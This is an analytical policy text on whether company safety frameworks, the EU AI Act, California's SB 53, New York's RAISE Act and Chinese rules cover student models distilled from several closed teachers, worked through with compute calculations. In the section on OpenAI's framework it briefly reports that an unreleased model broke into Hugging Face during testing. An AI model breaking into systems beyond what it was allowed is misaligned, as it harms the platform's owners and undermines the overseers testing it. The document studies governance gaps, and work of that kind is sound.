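A laboratory could run the experiment on a harmless task with the same structure. It would publish the teachers' stage scores and a forecast, train the student, and give it perhaps 100 attempts. If the student's true success rate is 64%, the measured rate will usually fall within ten points of it, which is close enough to distinguish the stage-based forecast from the 27% that the teachers' final scores suggest. To separate the effect of selection from that of the rest of the training, the laboratory would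 also need a second student with the same training but only one teacher. Results below the forecast would suggest that the student failed to learn or connect some skills. If students regularly scored above the product of the best teachers' stage scores, developers would need wider margins and could look for composition in those students.

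## How safety frameworks and laws treat models trained on other models

Direct tests and safety margins protect people only if developers have to use them. Each company's safety framework binds only that company, and most laws cover only models that took a great deal of computing power to train. A student model can take much less because it learns from models that have already been trained, so it may fall outside both the frameworks and the laws.

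Take an invented case. A Chinese company trains a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text, including 100 billion tokens from each of three closed American models. It then publishes the weights. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the student needs

$$6\times(3\times10^{10})\times10^{13}=1.8\times10^{24}$$

operations, a modest amount for a capable model.

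### Company frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers "Anthropic's models and actions", so it would apply to this student only if Anthropic had made it. Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July 2026, as current on December 2.

If Anthropic had made the student, it would have to assess the model regardless of the teachers' results. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly available models. It must provide a separate analysis when it releases a model only if it judges the model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed. The policy doesn't specify whether that means more capable overall or in one dangerous field. A student that trails Anthropic's best model on average but beats it at one kind of attack might therefore not be analysed until the next Risk Report. The system card, a document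 on a model's tests that Anthropic publishes at release, could provide some of the missing analysis sooner.

The policy also allows Anthropic to analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. The chapter on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) focuses on two models, Mythos 5 and "Model 2", and covers the others in about one page. Grouping saves work when one model is a smaller copy of another. It is riskier when a student has several teachers, because the student may resemble each teacher on ordinary tasks and still complete a dangerous task that none of them could.

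Which models the policy covers does not depend on training compute. The October 2024 version called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements. The current version has no such trigger, so a student model would not be exempt just because its training used little compute.

Distillation appears only in the change log of Anthropic's policy, as something outsiders might do to the company's models. In 2024, Anthropic dropped protection against "distillation attacks" from the security standard for its less capable models, reasoning that they had not reached potentially harmful thresholds. This reasoning applies to each teacher model separately, but a model below every threshold can still supply the one skill that a student model lacks.

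OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, covers new deployments that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, and its examples include "distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". But under a footnote, models that OpenAI distils from "a model" it has already found to be below the High level ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

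The footnote makes sense for a small copy of one large model, which will usually be weaker than the original. Its wording could also cover a student trained on three models that are each below High, but the assumption behind it is much less safe in that case. In the earlier two-stage example, the teachers' complementary scores would give good reason to expect an increase, but the framework doesn't require anyone to compare them. Whether an increase is "unexpected" also depends on what OpenAI predicted beforehand.

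OpenAI's framework also lists releasing a model's weights as a change that can make earlier reports on the model inapplicable. It recommends that testers fine-tune such a model, since outsiders will be able to do the same. If OpenAI had made the student, whose weights are published, these provisions would be a stronger reason for new tests than the provision on distillation.

OpenAI is rewriting this framework. According to Constantin, it is doing so because of Astra's hacking ability and because an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Neither reason involves distillation. OpenAI still used the existing framework to classify Astra on September 1.

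Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) likewise concerns the capabilities of frontier models. It is based on "Critical Capability Levels", and Google DeepMind says it has protocols to detect when models reach them at any point in their lifecycle. A distilled Google model could therefore reach a level even if it cost little to train. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls it an improvement but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. Outsiders would have little say if Google decided that a student model was only a minor variant of its teachers.

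### What a student changes for its teachers' developers

None of these frameworks binds the Chinese company. They could require the American companies to consider what other models learn from theirs, but they are vague on this point.

Anthropic recommends that all frontier developers show that their models will not make catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams significantly more likely, either through use of the developer's products or through theft of the model's weights. Someone who downloads a student model does neither. A broad reading could still include the student, because collecting its training text involves using Anthropic's products, but the policy doesn't settle the question. Anthropic also suggests that outside bodies decide which developers have to show this, while sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. A developer that saves money by distilling might be one of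 those smaller developers.

The student's release could even lead to weaker safeguards on its teachers. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. A student that reached High by learning from OpenAI's model could meet this condition if it were released without them. Before relaxing its requirements, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

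Anthropic can also consider other companies' models when it decides whether to go ahead with its own. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also acknowledge in the report any risks that are significant in absolute terms, even if its models add little to the risks that other models already pose.

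### Counting the teachers' compute

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The frameworks focus on what a model can do, but these laws mainly use training compute to determine which models need the closest attention.

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The provider must then evaluate the model and reduce serious risks. One of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, counts synthetic data generation as part of training compute, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines do the same.

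This rule seems well suited to distillation, but it adds little in practice. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. If each teacher uses 300 billion parameters per token, writing the student's 300 billion tokens takes

$$2\times(3\times10^{11})\times(3\times10^{11})=1.8\times10^{23}$$

operations, a tenth of the student's own training. If the teachers also produced ten hidden reasoning tokens for every visible one, the student's total would be $3.8\times10^{24}$, still less than 40% of the threshold. The developer could only estimate these figures, because it doesn't know how large the closed models are.

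The teachers' own training took far more compute. If each of the three teachers took $3\times10^{26}$ operations to train, adding that compute to the student's total would bring it to about 90 times the EU threshold. But the recital refers to generating data, not to training the model that generates it.

Counting all of the teachers' training compute would also cover too many models. The web now contains a lot of text written by leading models, so even a small model trained on ordinary web pages could exceed the threshold. A more workable rule might apply only when teachers' text makes up a substantial part of the training data, or count only a share of each teacher's compute. Either version would require developers to track which models wrote their training text.

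Without the hidden reasoning tokens, the student compares with the main legal thresholds as follows:

| Rule | Threshold in operations | Student's compute |
|---|---|---|
| EU guideline for a general-purpose model | $10^{23}$ | About 20 times the threshold |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | $10^{25}$ | About 20% of the threshold |
| California's definition of a frontier model | $10^{26}$ | About 2% of the threshold |

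The student is therefore a general-purpose model under the EU guidelines. If the company offers the model in the EU, the company has duties there even though it is based in China, such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content. Releasing the model under a free and open licence would exempt the company from most of the technical documentation. These basic duties do not include testing for dangerous capabilities.

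The Commission can still designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. It can consider benchmark results and the number of users, among other things, so it could designate a student model because of its capabilities. The developer would then have to carry out safety evaluations, whatever the model's licence. But the Commission would first need evidence about the student, and people might already have downloaded the weights by then.

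The EU guidelines have a separate rule for changes to a model's weights. A company that modifies another provider's model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. This rule could apply to someone who retrained the student, but the student is not a modification of its teachers because it shares none of their weights. Most fine-tuning takes far less than a third of the original compute, so someone who fine-tuned the student for hacking with little compute would not become a provider under this rule.

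### Evaluations that rely on another model

If the European Commission did designate the student as a model with systemic risk, its developer could use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that it complies. The Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of such models.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) allows a lighter process for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, the model's provider does not need independent external evaluators. The provider also does not need to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

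The new model is compared with one reference model at a time and must meet three main conditions. It must not create materially different ways for the risk to arise. It must score no higher than the reference model on any relevant light benchmark, apart from negligible differences. There must also be no known differences between the models, such as in capabilities or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk.

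Requiring the student to stay below a single model on every benchmark is stricter than requiring it to stay below the teacher envelope. In the earlier coding and biology example, the student scored below the better teacher in each subject, but it beat teacher A in biology and teacher B in coding. If these were the relevant benchmarks, neither teacher could serve as its reference model.

The company in the example could not use its closed teachers as reference models anyway, because the code requires a provider to know enough about the reference model, including its architecture, capabilities and safeguards. The code assumes that providers know this about their own models, but a customer who sees only text from a rival's model does not. The company could instead compare the student with one of its own earlier models, but the student would probably fail that comparison if it had learned much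 from the teachers.

The rule may miss some improvements because light benchmarks may not measure how well a model connects the stages of a task. A student could match its reference model on each separate skill and still be better at the whole task. The condition on known differences helps only if the developer has looked for such an improvement.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer applied to an earlier model. If the student had started from another company's weights, the compute used to train them could also count. But a teacher that only supplies text would not naturally count as an earlier version of the student, and the definition does not mention synthetic data.

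The student therefore falls far below the California threshold. The law's main duties, such as publishing a framework for catastrophic risks, apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Even if the Chinese company had that much revenue and had trained another model above the threshold, this student would still not be a frontier model.

SB 53 does affect the teachers' developers, since it requires large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI's relevant framework is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the requirements of both SB 53 and the EU code. It overlaps with the *Preparedness Framework* but is a separate document, so the *Preparedness Framework*'s footnote on distilled models is not automatically part of OpenAI's duties in California.

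New York came closer to regulating such students. Under the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, a model counted as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from another frontier model and spent more than $5 million on compute. The bill defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. That definition clearly includes training on text, but it describes a student that resembles one larger teacher.

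Even this wording would probably not have covered the student in the example. Suppose a processor performs $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour. Training the student would then take 1.25 million processor-hours and cost about $2.5 million, half the minimum. The bill's main duties also applied only to developers that had spent a total of more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. A company that relied on cheap distillation might never spend that much.

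Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. The agreed starting date was January 1, 2027. The distillation clause matters most for somewhat larger students, such as one that costs $20 million to train and belongs to a company with large models of its own. If the amended act uses California's definition, it would not cover that student either, because the student's own training would still take far fewer than $10^{26}$ operations.

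### Chinese rules and company commitments

China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply more directly to the student's developer. They cover services offered to the public in China and require developers to use training data and foundation models from lawful sources. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment. These duties don't depend on a compute threshold, so they would apply to a chatbot built on the student and offered to the public there.

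The measures focus largely on content, personal data and intellectual property, and do not address whether a model combines dangerous abilities from several teachers. They may also not cover a company that only publishes weights, without offering a service to the Chinese public. The requirement for lawful data could matter if the company broke the teachers' terms of use to obtain their text, but text obtained with permission could produce an equally dangerous student.

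Voluntary commitments come closer to addressing the problem. Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Signatories promised to assess their frontier models before deployment, set thresholds for intolerable risks, and not deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments define frontier models by how their capabilities compare with those of the most advanced models, so a student model could qualify even if it was cheap to train. The commitments are not legally binding, and each company chooses its own thresholds and tests.

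Tse and colleagues' 2026 framework for open-weight models fits this case better because it recommends new tests after a material change in training data and extra caution with open weights. A company that followed it would have to test the student model even if all three teachers were below the threshold.

### Proposals against distillation

In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act. The bill would have the US government identify foreign actors that improperly extract the capabilities of closed American models, and would allow sanctions against them. It could therefore apply to the company in the example even if the student model were harmless and took very little compute to train.

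The bill is mainly about how a company gets its training material. It would not require anyone to test the student, and it would presumably not cover the same student if the teachers' owners had consented to the training. It also would not target an American laboratory that combined its own specialist models. The bill could still reduce the risk by discouraging some companies from collecting text from several teachers, but sanctions after a release would not remove copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.

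OpenAI is concerned about the capabilities that distillation transfers, as well as the copying. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, argues that distillation creates safety risks and gives particular attention to protecting reasoning that could help with hacking. OpenAI uses model changes, safeguards, detection and enforcement to counter campaigns to extract its models' abilities.

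Such defences may keep some dangerous skills out of the student's training text, but each provider sees only the requests that reach its own models. In the example, one teacher might supply harmless debugging help, another general biology and the third long-term planning, so each provider might see nothing dangerous in its own share. The providers would be more likely to recognise the combination if they shared information about suspicious requests, but only the student's developer would know which text it had used for training.
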